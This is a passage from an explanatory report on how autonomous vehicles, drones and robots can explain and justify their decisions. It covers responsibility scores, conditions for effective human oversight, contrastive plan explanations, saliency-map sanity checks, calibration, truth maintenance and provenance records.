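The scores also depend on the measure used, so the detector's 2/3 should not be read as its supplier's share of the damages. An older measure, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, takes the smallest set of corrections that would prevent the outcome only if the component is among them. The component's score is 1 divided by the number of corrections in that set. This gives the detector 1, and the radar and the planner 1/2 each. The ranking is the same, but the detector now has twice the planner's score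 instead of four times. The 2021 survey accepts that a responsibility value may mean little as a number but still rank events usefully.

A high value also does not show that anyone did wrong. The detector may have performed as well in the dark as its supplier promised, while the person who chose the planner's setting may have had no good reason for it. Norms enter these methods only through the specification. A model checker's proof that a car never exceeds the speed limit helps to justify the car's speed only if the model is accurate and no other norm called for driving more slowly.

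### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Analysis after a crash comes too late for someone who is supposed to prevent it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a human supervisor can reduce the risk from an AI system, and propose four conditions. These are easiest to see in the case of an operator watching ten delivery drones, one of which is heading for closed airspace.

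The operator needs causal power, meaning she can change what the drone does. She lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if the company ignores her commands by default. She also needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation. She must realise that the drone is about to enter closed airspace and know which command would prevent it, but she does not have to understand everything about the drone.

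She also needs self-control, meaning the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job too monotonous for any normal person to keep her mind on. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. If her bonus depends on the number of deliveries, she may notice the danger and still let the drone fly on.

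Explanation contributes to epistemic access. In an overview of 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues link a system's understandability only to this condition. Understandability isn't sufficient for epistemic access, because training and expertise also affect what an operator knows, and under time pressure she may not be able to use an explanation she would otherwise have understood.

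Good performance can undermine oversight too. When a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and after a long period without trouble they may become careless. If the operator isn't looking at the screen, a clear message about closed airspace won't help her. Making her answerable for her decisions may keep her attentive. But if she has to file a report each time she overrides a drone, she may stop intervening.

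On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. This fits the earlier case of Herbert, the hiring manager, who could reject the software's recommendation but lacked epistemic access. The account also implies that a company cannot make its operator responsible by giving her excellent explanations if her override doesn't work.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act includes some of the same requirements, since a supervisor needs epistemic access to interpret a system's output and causal power to override it, but it barely addresses intentions. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the article's list of what a supervisor must be able to do mentions the system's output but not its input. When the car braked for a shadow, its output, "pedestrian ahead", was clear, but a remote assistant could discover the mistake only by looking at the input,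 the camera image.

The links between the 16 factors and the four conditions are mostly theoretical, and Sterz and colleagues say that some need considerable empirical research. Two later papers develop the idea. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on co-design workshops and research on job design, and argues that operators are more likely to have fitting intentions if their job is motivating and satisfying. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This check is useful because a company could claim that its operators meet all four conditions even if they keep missing the same errors.

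### From models to real machines

The most impressive result for responsibility values so far comes from the 2025 paper, in which Baier and colleagues analysed a model of a medical laboratory. Ten centrifuges test samples by measuring how far each sample soaks into a strip in three minutes. An infected sample moves 2 or 3 centimetres a minute and a clean one at most 1, so a centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has travelled at least 4 centimetres. A model checker found that the lab could report more clean samples than it had received. The code was hundreds of lines long, and the counterexample did not show which part was wrong.

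The analysis gave a value of 1/2 to centrifuge 5, 1/2 to the scheduler that hands out the work, and 0 to everything else. Centrifuge 5 had a "less than or equal to" sign where it should have had an equals sign, so it could stop before the three minutes were up. The scheduler worked correctly, but it shared the responsibility because it could have avoided using centrifuge 5. Someone still had to read the code to find out which of the two was faulty, but didn't have to check any other components.

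Analyzing the lab model required a new algorithm. The obvious method is to test every group of components, but the number of groups doubles with each component added. This is practical for up to roughly thirty components, which form about a billion groups. The lab model's 53 modules and shared actions form about nine quadrillion.

The new method begins with everything in one block and tests whether control of the block could change the outcome. It then keeps splitting the blocks that matter and leaves the others whole. On a laptop, it analysed the lab in under 30 seconds. It found the single responsible state in a test model of nearly a million states in under two seconds. The method saves no time when every component matters, and it failed to finish within a minute on some models unless the researchers chose the right splitting rule.

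Baier and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that the speed of the analysis depends more on the number of components than on the number of states. This suits a modular car, which might have a dozen modules. Writing the model is harder. If the engineers leave out low sun, the model checker may certify that the car never brakes needlessly, even though the real car will brake for shadows. The tool also doesn't accept probabilities, so it cannot account for one sensor error being much rarer than another.

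Some of the centre's work has been used on real aircraft. Its researcher Bernd Finkbeiner and colleagues developed monitors for the German Aerospace Center's unmanned aircraft in RTLola, a language for writing formal rules about streams of sensor data. The monitors check the data during flight and can warn when a hazard arises. This is a valuable safety measure, but detecting a violation is easier than explaining it. The laboratory study analysed a model, not a working lab's software, so it is weak evidence that responsibility values would help investigators of real accidents.

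Large neural networks are a bigger obstacle. A transition system requires a list of states, or at least a compact description of them, and a network that takes in camera images has far too many states for that. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible black-and-white images. Engineers can instead treat the whole network as one component, as they could in the night-time crash, where the detector could well have been a neural network. The analysis would then show that a correct detection would have prevented the crash, but not why the network missed the pedestrian. It would reveal even less about an end-to-end driving model, which would be the only component and so would receive a value of 1 after every avoidable crash.

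CPEC has a project on neural networks that choose actions in real time, so its researchers recognise the problem. Their explanations are more developed for planners that compare explicit plans, which the next section covers. Even when each module has a good explanation, someone still has to connect the explanations, which a later section covers.

Other researchers use the same Shapley formula to explain finished networks, treating the network's inputs, such as regions of a camera image, as the players. The values show how much each input contributed to the output. The researchers don't need to model the system or change it, so they can apply the method to networks that CPEC's verification methods cannot handle. But an engineer who learns that a dark patch on the road contributed most to the label "pedestrian" still doesn't know whether the planner would have braked without it, or whether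 the lidar data could have corrected the mistake. To find out, she needs a car whose designers kept the components' contributions separate and recorded them.

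## How can a system explain what it perceived and what it planned?

A planner compares possible actions, so people can ask why it chose one action rather than another. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, so people usually ask what in the image led it to report a pedestrian. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues note in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) that much of the literature on explainable AI deals with a single neural network or even a single neuron. Few studies explain a whole system with interacting parts, such as a car.

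### Forcing the alternative into the plan

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions about them. All but 11 began with "why", and about nine in ten were contrastive, asking why the plan did A rather than B. Questioners often leave B unsaid, which can cause misunderstandings. When someone asked the thief Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there, which explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

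A good answer establishes either that the planner could not have done B or that B would have been no better, a condition that *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) states formally. Krarup and colleagues check this by making the planner do B:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the action.
2. The software turns B into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem.
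3. The original planner solves the new problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan also solves the original problem.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs, and can ask another question.

One example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 must go to shelf 6, and pallet 2 must go from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can store a pallet there, and it can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Only one robot fits at each shelf. In the planner's solution, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry moves both pallets.

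A user notices that Tom passes shelf 6 early on and asks why it doesn't load pallet 2 while it is there. The software adds "Tom has loaded pallet 2" to the goals, so the planner must include this action in its plan. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, which is 3.499 minutes longer than the original. Tom sets up shelf 1, returns to shelf 6 for the pallet, and carries it to shelf 1. Meanwhile, Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 minutes because Tom needs shelf 6.

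The same method answers other questions about this plan.

| Question | What the new plan must include | Duration in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | Nothing extra | 20.003 |
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | Tom loads pallet 2 | 23.502 |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 1 so early? | Tom does this at least 8 minutes later | 27.501 |
| Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4? | Tom sets up shelf 4 | 23.004 |
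| The same question, with a stricter constraint | Setting up shelf 4 helps to achieve a goal | 29.003 |

The plans for shelf 4 show that a planner can meet a constraint based on the user's question without answering the question. In the shorter plan, Tom sets up the shelf but nobody uses it. The stricter constraint rules this out, so Tom puts pallet 1 on shelf 4, picks it up again and continues to shelf 6. The user can reasonably conclude that shelf 4 doesn't help with this job, but neither plan proves it.

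The comparison also depends on how good the planner is. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about standard test problems. The typical answer took less than four seconds longer to compute than the original plan, but in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. In those cases, the user doesn't know whether B is impossible or just hard to plan. The failure rate was highest for questions about why an action was in the plan at all, which the software answers by forbidding the action. The planner failed on 30 of these 120 questions, and people in the first study asked this type most often.

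On the harder problems, the new plan was often better than the original. In the most extreme case, replacing one action cut the plan's duration by about a third, from 256 to 171. Since the new plan also solves the original problem, there was no good reason to prefer the first one. The method's advantage is that it exposes such mistakes, which a plausible defence of the first plan would have hidden.

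Even a correct comparison shows only that B is worse by the planner's own measure, here the time taken. In a second study, some participants also wanted to know the rules and logic behind the choice. A planner that minimises time can't justify its plan on grounds of safety or fairness. Krarup and colleagues describe an extension that begins to address this. Someone supplies a moral principle and assigns values to actions and outcomes, and the software checks whether each plan is permissible under that principle. The resulting justification depends on the principle and values that the person chose.

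### Goals that exclude one another

Comparing costs is less helpful when a system cannot achieve everything people want from it and they want to know why it gave up a particular goal. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) proposes answering "why not A?" by listing the other goals that A would have ruled out.

The method uses plan properties, statements that are true or false of a plan, such as "the drone keeps away from the school". It searches for dependencies between these properties that hold across all possible plans. One important kind is a minimal conflict, a set of properties that no plan can satisfy together, though some plan can satisfy the rest if any one is dropped.

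Suppose a drone's battery holds 10 units of energy, and people want four things from today's flight:

| Property | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| Deliver to the farm | 5 |
| Deliver to the clinic | 4 |
| Photograph the reservoir | 6 |
| Keep away from the school | 3 |

If the amounts simply add up, there are three minimal conflicts. The farm and the reservoir need 11 units. The farm, the clinic and the detour around the school need 12, although any two of them fit. The clinic, the reservoir and the detour need 13, and again any two fit.

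The drone flies over the school and uses 9 units to deliver to the farm and the clinic. When the head teacher asks why the drone didn't avoid the school, the software finds the conflicts that involve the detour. It can answer that the drone could not have avoided the school and still served both the farm and the clinic.

The software can also calculate which goals people would have to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a minimal correction set as a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. The drone's plan left out the reservoir and the detour. Another plan could have left out the reservoir and the clinic instead, keeping the farm and the detour and using 8 units.

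The head teacher can use this explanation to challenge the decision. She may argue that the clinic's parcel could have waited until tomorrow, and the software can't settle that, because it finds conflicts between goals without ranking them. But the explanation doesn't depend on which plan the planner happened to find. If the analysis is complete, it rules out any plan that would have satisfied everyone.

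The drawback is the amount of computation. As with CPEC's responsibility values, the number of combinations doubles with each added property, and the number of minimal conflicts can also grow exponentially. Eifler and colleagues report that finding all the dependencies was reasonably feasible on adapted benchmark problems, and that answering one user's question was considerably easier. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues developed faster algorithms and allowed more complex properties. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests giving the reader less to go through by showing only the conflicts that their latest demand created. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* adds a language model so people can discuss the conflicts in ordinary language.

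### Reasons from beliefs and goals

Some robots act by choosing from a library of short plans written by their programmers, rather than searching through many plans. Each plan has conditions for its use, and the program picks one that fits its current beliefs and goals. Computer scientists call such a program a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a prototype that explains a BDI agent's actions by working backwards through a log.

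In one example, a robot lifts a piece of rubble. The log shows that the robot had selected a plan containing this action. It selected the plan because it had the goal of holding rubble and its beliefs met the plan's conditions. The user can click on a belief, such as one about position (5, 5), to ask where it came from. A small dictionary translates the program's code into English.

Koeman and colleagues also applied the method to a drone that inspects oil rigs. The drone chooses a path between a rig's legs based on wind speed, wind direction and how much risk it may take. The drone's developers thought expert operators would find the explanations useful, but nobody had formally tested them.

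These explanations are faithful to the decision program because they come from a log of the events that made it act. This is the kind of record Langley wanted. But if a belief came from the sensors, the chain of reasons ends with the word "percept", so the explanation for the car that brakes for a shadow would stop at the false belief.

The prototype also can't answer "why not?" questions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) adds this ability by leaving out reasons that the action and its alternative share. In its example, an agent getting coffee uses its own card instead of someone else's. The explanation consists of one belief, that its own card was available, and one preference, for using its own card. It leaves out the goal of getting coffee because that was a reason for either action.

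Leaving out shared reasons makes an answer shorter, but it can hide a mistake. Suppose someone asks why the car braked for a shadow instead of swerving. The false belief that a pedestrian was ahead is a reason for both actions, so the answer would omit it. The explanation might cite the occupied next lane and the car's preference for braking over a collision. Both statements could be true, but the questioner would not learn that the car had mistaken the shadow for a pedestrian.

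### Finding causes by simulating other drives

A car's plan depends on what other drivers will do, which nobody knows for certain. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that looks for causes by simulating many ways the same drive could have gone.

In the leading example, another vehicle cuts in front of an autonomous car and slows down to turn right. The autonomous car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 continuations, drawing the other driver's destination and path from the car's predictions. The car changes lanes in some simulations and stays in its lane in others.

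CEMA then looks for two kinds of cause. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares the rewards the planner received with and without it. Rewards are the quantities the planner tries to improve, such as travel time and smoothness. For each reward $r$, CEMA calculates

$$\Delta_r = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{no lane change}].$$

Suppose the car takes 21 seconds on average to reach its destination when it changes lanes and 27 seconds when it doesn't, and never crashes in either case. The difference is −6 seconds for travel time and 0 for collisions, so CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes saves time. CEMA ranks the rewards by the size of these differences. The ranking therefore depends on how engineers scale each reward, because there is no obvious way to compare 6 seconds with an amount of discomfort.

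To find out what the other driver contributed, CEMA rewinds further, to a point before the car's previous action. It describes each simulation by features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us" or "vehicle 1 stops". It then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict from these features whether the car will change lanes. CEMA treats the features with the largest weights as causes, which here include the other vehicle cutting in and slowing down.

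Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated traffic scenarios, and the causes it identified agreed with explanations that experts had written. When they increased the number of vehicles in the lane-change scenario to 20, CEMA still identified the main causes, even though most of the 180 features were irrelevant. The results also changed little when it ran fewer simulations or used less accurate predictions. The 200 people surveyed rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones that other members of the public had written. However, the researchers translated each question into code by hand, so the tests didn't show whether CEMA could interpret a passenger's question.

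Another scenario shows that a good explanation may not justify a decision. The car must give way at a junction, but it pulls out without stopping because an approaching vehicle has stopped to turn left. CEMA explains that stopping would have taken longer and that no collision would have occurred, because the other vehicle had stopped to turn left. But the planner's rewards cover only travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination, not traffic rules, so CEMA cannot explain to the passenger whether the car was entitled to go. Several participants said they would prefer cars to drive more cautiously, which is an objection to the decision itself that no explanation can resolve.

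CEMA would also struggle with the car that brakes for a shadow. In the tests, the car always knew where nearby vehicles were and how fast they were moving. If the car mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, all 100 simulations would start with that pedestrian. CEMA might find that the car brakes when the pedestrian steps into the lane and drives on when she stays on the kerb, but it would not simulate what the car does when she isn't there.

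The other planning methods have the same limit. If an engineer uses Krarup and colleagues' method to force the planner to keep driving, the planner predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian. The comparison is correct for the scene the planner received, but that scene is wrong. She has to examine perception to find the mistake.

### Heat maps and their sanity checks

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts influenced a neural network's output. An engineer might hope to see whether the network output "pedestrian" because of the shadow, the kerb or a poster of a person on a bus stop.

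The simplest maps use gradients. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for "pedestrian" and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map shows the size of $\partial f / \partial x_i$, or how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a tiny model with two pixels,

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

the gradients are just the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If $w_1$ is 3 and $w_2$ is 0.5, the first pixel is six times as bright on the map. If somebody replaces the weights, the map changes.

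Some popular methods lack that last property. Adebayo and colleagues used this two-pixel example to introduce a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heat maps before and after. They randomised the whole network at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from layer to layer. A randomised network has lost what it learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It could memorise the labels but not learn any real connection between them and the images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

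According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the 2018 study found that the maps produced by Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Both methods had done well on earlier measures of quality. One reason the problem went unnoticed is that some maps work much like edge detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that such maps can look coherent even when they are unrelated to the network's decision. For example, an ordinary edge filter could draw a crisp outline of a pedestrian without any network, and the outline would still look like a good explanation of the label "pedestrian".

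This matters for the car that braked for a shadow. A low sun casts shadows with sharp edges, and if the heat map highlights any sharp edge, it will highlight the shadow whether or not the network relied on it. Engineers may then spend months collecting images of shadows to fix a fault that had another cause.

Later researchers have revised the 2018 findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods on images. All the methods that left the gradients unmodified as they passed back through the network produced different heat maps when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradients by discarding negative values. The 2018 findings are therefore a reason to distrust particular methods rather than heat maps in general.

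*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test. If an image contains only one object, a good map for a trained network and a map for a random network may both highlight it. The study therefore used images with several objects, and trained one network to identify the shape in an image and another to identify the digit. A good map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, as did ordinary gradients. The study still accepts that a map can't explain a network it doesn't depend on.

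*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both original tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses because they locate objects as well as naming them. The tests can rule out a method, but passing them shows only that its map depends on the network's weights. The map may still highlight the wrong pixels, and as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out, researchers generally don't know what the correct map would look like.

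### Editing the image and reporting uncertainty

Engineers can test a suspected cause more directly by removing it from the image and running the detector again. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.87, and an engineer suspects that a shadow caused the report. She paints over the shadow to match the surrounding road, and the confidence falls to 0.05. She then restores the shadow and paints over a nearby litter bin instead, and the confidence is 0.86. This is good evidence that the shadow caused the false detection. The test doesn't require the network's weights, so she can use it even when a supplier won't share them.

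The main difficulty is that painting over the shadow also adds something to the image. A smooth grey patch may look unlike anything in the training data, and the detector may react to the patch instead of to the missing shadow. The engineer can reduce this risk by filling the gap in several ways and by painting over areas of the same size elsewhere. A later section covers experiments in which researchers remove objects from the images they give to driving VLA models.

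Perception software can also report how sure it is. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that detections with a stated confidence of $p$ are correct in a proportion $p$ of cases:

$$\Pr(\text{object is real} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

Engineers check whether a detector's confidence scores are accurate by running it on labelled images it hasn't seen before. If only 70% of the objects it reports with 90% confidence are real, they can adjust the scale so that it reports 70% instead.

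A calibrated probability can help to justify a decision that turns out to be mistaken. If hitting a pedestrian is a hundred times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 1%. If a car braked because it estimated a 40% chance of a pedestrian, that estimate could justify the decision even if the road turned out to be empty. If the car had recorded only "pedestrian ahead", the record would be false.

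Calibration is measured on average, so a well-calibrated detector can still be overconfident in particular conditions. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians with 90% confidence, and 900 are real, which is perfect calibration. Fifty of the reports come from streets with a low sun, and only 20 of those, or 40%, are real. Of the other 950, which come from streets in normal light, 880 are real, or about 93%. Engineers who suspect that a low sun causes errors can check calibration separately for it, but they can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of.

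When a detector overlooks a pedestrian completely, which may be when people most need a confidence score, there is also no detection to score. A heat map for "pedestrian" doesn't help much either, unless an engineer already knows that someone was there.

A heat map or a calibrated score does not show whether a detection affected the car's action. For example, the car may have correctly identified a person on the pavement while it was braking for a red light.

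### Probing the planner with objects that aren't there

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, connect perception to planning by asking where an object would change the car's action. To save computation, their software first examines a low-resolution copy of the camera image, then uses the planner to decide which parts to examine in high resolution.

They compare this with a driver who checks her blind spot before changing lanes. She looks because a car there would change what she does, even if she has no reason to expect one. She doesn't need to check when she drives straight on.

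The software does the same by adding imaginary objects to the planner's list, one at a time. If $S$ is the list of detected objects and $\pi(S)$ is the action the planner chooses, the sensitive region is

$$Z(S) = \{\, x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S) \,\},$$

where $o_x$ is an imaginary object with position and motion $x$. The software also finds the "support", a set of detections that is enough to keep the current action in place. It examines both the sensitive region and the support in high resolution, updates the list, and repeats the process until there is nothing new to check.

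The main tests use a simple braking controller. It considers objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path and up to 80 metres ahead, and calculates how sharply the car must brake to stop in time. For a stationary object at distance $d$, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d$. The controller slows the car if the required deceleration is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s².

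At 50 km/h, an imaginary pedestrian 25 metres ahead requires about 3.9 m/s², so the car brakes hard. The same formula shows where an overlooked stationary object would matter:

| What the car is doing | Where an overlooked object would change this |
|---|---|
| Keeping its speed | Anywhere in its path up to 80 metres ahead |
| Slowing down | In its path up to about 28 metres ahead |
| Braking hard | Nowhere, because it can't choose a stronger action |

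When the car brakes hard because it mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the sensitive region is empty and the false pedestrian is the only support for braking. The software examines the part of the image where it detected the pedestrian in high resolution. If it no longer detects one, the planner goes back to maintaining speed, and the software then checks the path ahead for anything it missed.

The support also includes objects that removing one object at a time can miss. If two pedestrians are in the lane and each is close enough to require hard braking, removing either one leaves the action unchanged, so a simple removal test would miss both pedestrians, even though both are in the support. When Pham Cong and colleagues used only objects whose individual removal changed the action, their software corrected significantly fewer errors on all three driving datasets.

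On 97.5% to 98.7% of frames in those datasets, the software chose the same action as a system that examined the whole image in high resolution, while using about a quarter of the pixels. It was particularly good at finding overlooked objects. With every relevant detection deleted from the low-resolution list, it still recovered 93% to 97% of the relevant objects, compared with 21% to 26% for two methods that start from existing detections. Choosing regions by the detector's uncertainty also worked less well, which supports the point that uncertainty about an object differs from its importance to the decision.

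The researchers did not set out to explain decisions, but an engineer could use the same probes to do so. The support identifies the detections she would have to defend to justify braking, so she knows which heat maps and confidence scores to examine. She can use the sensitive region to answer "what would you do if someone were standing there?", the kind of question that level 4 of IEEE 7001 covers. In the red-light example, the probes would show that the person on the pavement did not affect the braking.

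They would not show that the remaining detections were true, because the high-resolution system used as the standard of comparison also makes mistakes. On Argoverse-HD, one of the datasets, only 44% of the episodes in which the probing software braked required braking, according to human labels, compared with 34% for the high-resolution system. If a shadow also looks like a person in high resolution, closer inspection will leave it in the support.

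Pham Cong and colleagues prove that their method reproduces the high-resolution action for two types of planner if the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one and the crops cover the sensitive region. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The proof does not cover a more complex planner that the researchers treated as a black box, but the method also worked well on it in experiments. But every planner they tested accepts a list of objects. An end-to-end network has no such list, so an engineer who wants to know how it would react to a pedestrian has to add one to the camera image.

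## What would it take to trace a justification back to its sources?

Methods for explaining planning take the list of detected objects as given, and methods for explaining perception stop once the network has labelled those objects. Justifying a car's decision to brake requires combining the two and then tracing the detections back to their sources. The car braked because its plan called for it. The planner chose that plan because of its goals, the traffic rules and its belief that a pedestrian was ahead. That belief rested on detections, which depended on sensor readings, a map, the images engineers used to train the detector, and numbers people typed in.

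### What each link needs

| Link | What someone must record | What makes the link sound |
|---|---|---|
| From the action to the plan | The command, its time and the plan behind it | The vehicle did what the plan specified. |
| From the plan to goals, rules and beliefs | The alternatives, their scores and the version of each belief the planner used | No alternative was better by those goals and rules. |
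| From goals and rules to people | Who set them, and why | That person had the authority, and the reason is a good one. |
| From a belief to detections | Which reports the software combined, and how | It weighed them correctly and counted nothing twice. |
| From a detection to sensor readings | The image or scan, the detector's version and its confidence | The detector is reliable in such conditions. |
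| From a reading to the street | The time, the calibration and any faults | The sensor was working and correctly aligned. |
| From a map entry to a survey | The date and source | The street has not changed since. |
| From the detector to its data | The training and test images, their labels and the results | The tests covered conditions like these. |
| From human input to a person | Who entered it, when, and what she could see | She was in a position to know. |

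A justification can be fully recorded and still contain a faulty step. When an autonomous car brakes for a shadow, the record may include every step from the sensor data to the braking, but the justification fails where the detector misclassified a dark patch of road as a person.

A belief can also become false after the system forms it but before the planner uses it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot may interpret an instruction correctly and still plan for the wrong place if its world model is out of date. The software it describes keeps every earlier state of the world model and stores predictions separately from observations. An investigator can then tell whether the robot observed a cup on the shelf or only predicted one there because it had planned to put it there.

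### Storing reasons with beliefs

Computer scientists have had a way to store such connections for almost fifty years. A truth maintenance system is a program that stores another program's beliefs and the reasons for them, and withdraws any belief that loses its support. Jon Doyle of MIT described one in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) and developed it in *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979).

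Each belief is a "node", and a node may have several justifications, each a different way of deriving it. The main type of justification contains two lists of nodes, and is valid if the program currently believes every node on the first and none on the second. Doyle calls a node "in" if the program has a valid reason to believe it and "out" otherwise, so a node that is out is not necessarily false.

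Here is how a car might store its reasons for braking:

| Node | Nodes that must be in | Nodes that must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a person | None | None |
| The camera is working normally | None | The camera is dazzled |
| A pedestrian is ahead | The camera reports a person; the camera is working normally | None |
| Brake | A pedestrian is ahead | None |

The first node is a premise. Both its lists are empty, so the program always believes it. The second is an assumption, which the program believes only because it has no evidence against it. If a light sensor detects glare on the lens, "the camera is dazzled" comes in and the assumption goes out. The belief that there is a pedestrian and the decision to brake then go out too. The program no longer has a reason to believe that the road is blocked, but it hasn't concluded that the road is clear. A sensible designer would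 add a rule to slow down whenever the camera is dazzled.

A belief has well-founded support if valid justifications lead to it from the program's basic hypotheses without going in a circle. A car's software can easily produce circular justifications. Suppose the tracker predicts a pedestrian because the detector reported one a moment ago, and the detector accepts weaker evidence where the tracker predicts one. Each could then sustain the other's false belief after the shadow has gone. A truth maintenance system would drop both beliefs, because neither has any support from outside the circle.

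Doyle's system also responds to contradictions. If the lidar indicates that the same stretch of road is empty, the program traces both beliefs back to their assumptions, here that the camera and the lidar are working normally. It records that these assumptions cannot both hold in this case and withdraws one of them. The search is narrower because it covers only assumptions that contributed to the conflict. But the logic does not determine which sensor is wrong. The program also treats ordinary deductions as correct and looks for errors only among assumptions. If the real mistake were a rule that anything person-shaped is a person, the program would instead withdraw the assumption that one of the sensors is working.

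### A braking decision in numbers

Nodes that are either in or out are too crude for a car, which has to weigh uncertain reports. Suppose a car brakes if it puts the probability of a pedestrian ahead above 0.20. Before it considers either sensor's report, it starts from a prior probability of 0.02, based on how often pedestrians step out on such streets. A report from the camera multiplies the odds by 12, and a report from the radar multiplies them by 3. If the two sensors err independently of each other, the car can multiply all of these together:

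$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 12 \times 3 \approx 0.735, \qquad p = \frac{0.735}{1 + 0.735} \approx 0.42.$$

To see what each report contributes, an engineer can leave it out and repeat the calculation.

| Reports included | Odds | Probability | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.020 | 0.020 | No |
| Radar | 0.061 | 0.058 | No |
| Camera | 0.245 | 0.197 | No |
| Camera and radar | 0.735 | 0.42 | Yes |

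The decision needs both reports, although the camera contributes far more. The radar would only have to multiply the odds by about 1.02 to raise the camera's 0.197 above the threshold, while the camera would have to multiply the radar's odds by more than 4 to cross it.

With more sensors, the reports that are enough for a decision can differ from those it requires. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates the two because a sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a failure, but changing one part of it may not prevent the failure. For that they need a necessary explanation. Suppose the car also has a thermal camera whose report multiplies the odds by 3. The ordinary camera and the radar are still sufficient for braking, but the car would also brake without the radar's report, because the thermal camera's would replace it.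 Only the ordinary camera's report is now necessary, since the other two together give just 0.155.

The justification for braking also depends on the prior of 0.02. On a street where the prior was 0.005, the same two reports would give a probability of 0.15 and the car would drive on. With a prior of 0.03, perhaps near a school, the camera's report alone would be enough to make the car brake. Anyone checking the decision would therefore have to know where the 0.02 came from and whether it was right for this street at this hour.

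The threshold is a designer's choice, and no sensor data can establish it. If a pedestrian is there with probability $p$, hitting her would be $H$ times as bad as braking for nothing. Braking is then the better choice if

$$pH > 1 - p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1 + H}.$$

A threshold of 0.20 corresponds to $H = 4$, which means that hitting a pedestrian is only four times as bad as a needless stop. Few people would accept that. With the earlier ratio of a hundred to one, the threshold would be about 0.01, and the prior alone would exceed it. The car would then have to drive more slowly on such streets or respond more gently than by braking hard. A log that listed only the two detections and the number 0.42 would omit the prior, the threshold and the ratio behind it.

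The factor of 12 also has a source. Engineers might have found in tests that the camera reports a person in 90% of scenes that contain one and in 7.5% of scenes that don't, and 90 divided by 7.5 is 12. If low sun raised the rate of false reports to 30%, the factor would fall to 3. The camera and radar together would then give a probability of only 0.155, so by the car's own standard it should not have braked.

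### Records that someone can replay

An investigator can redo such a calculation only if the car recorded the numbers. She needs a record, called provenance, of where each piece of information came from and what people or programs did to it.

*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents software that records the sources of a robot's beliefs. Each version of the robot's world model has a number and lists objects, the relations between them, the observations that support them and a confidence for each. Programs can't overwrite a version and can only submit an update, which creates the next one. If the planner records that it used version 212, an investigator can replay the updates from the start to recover exactly what the robot believed at that moment.

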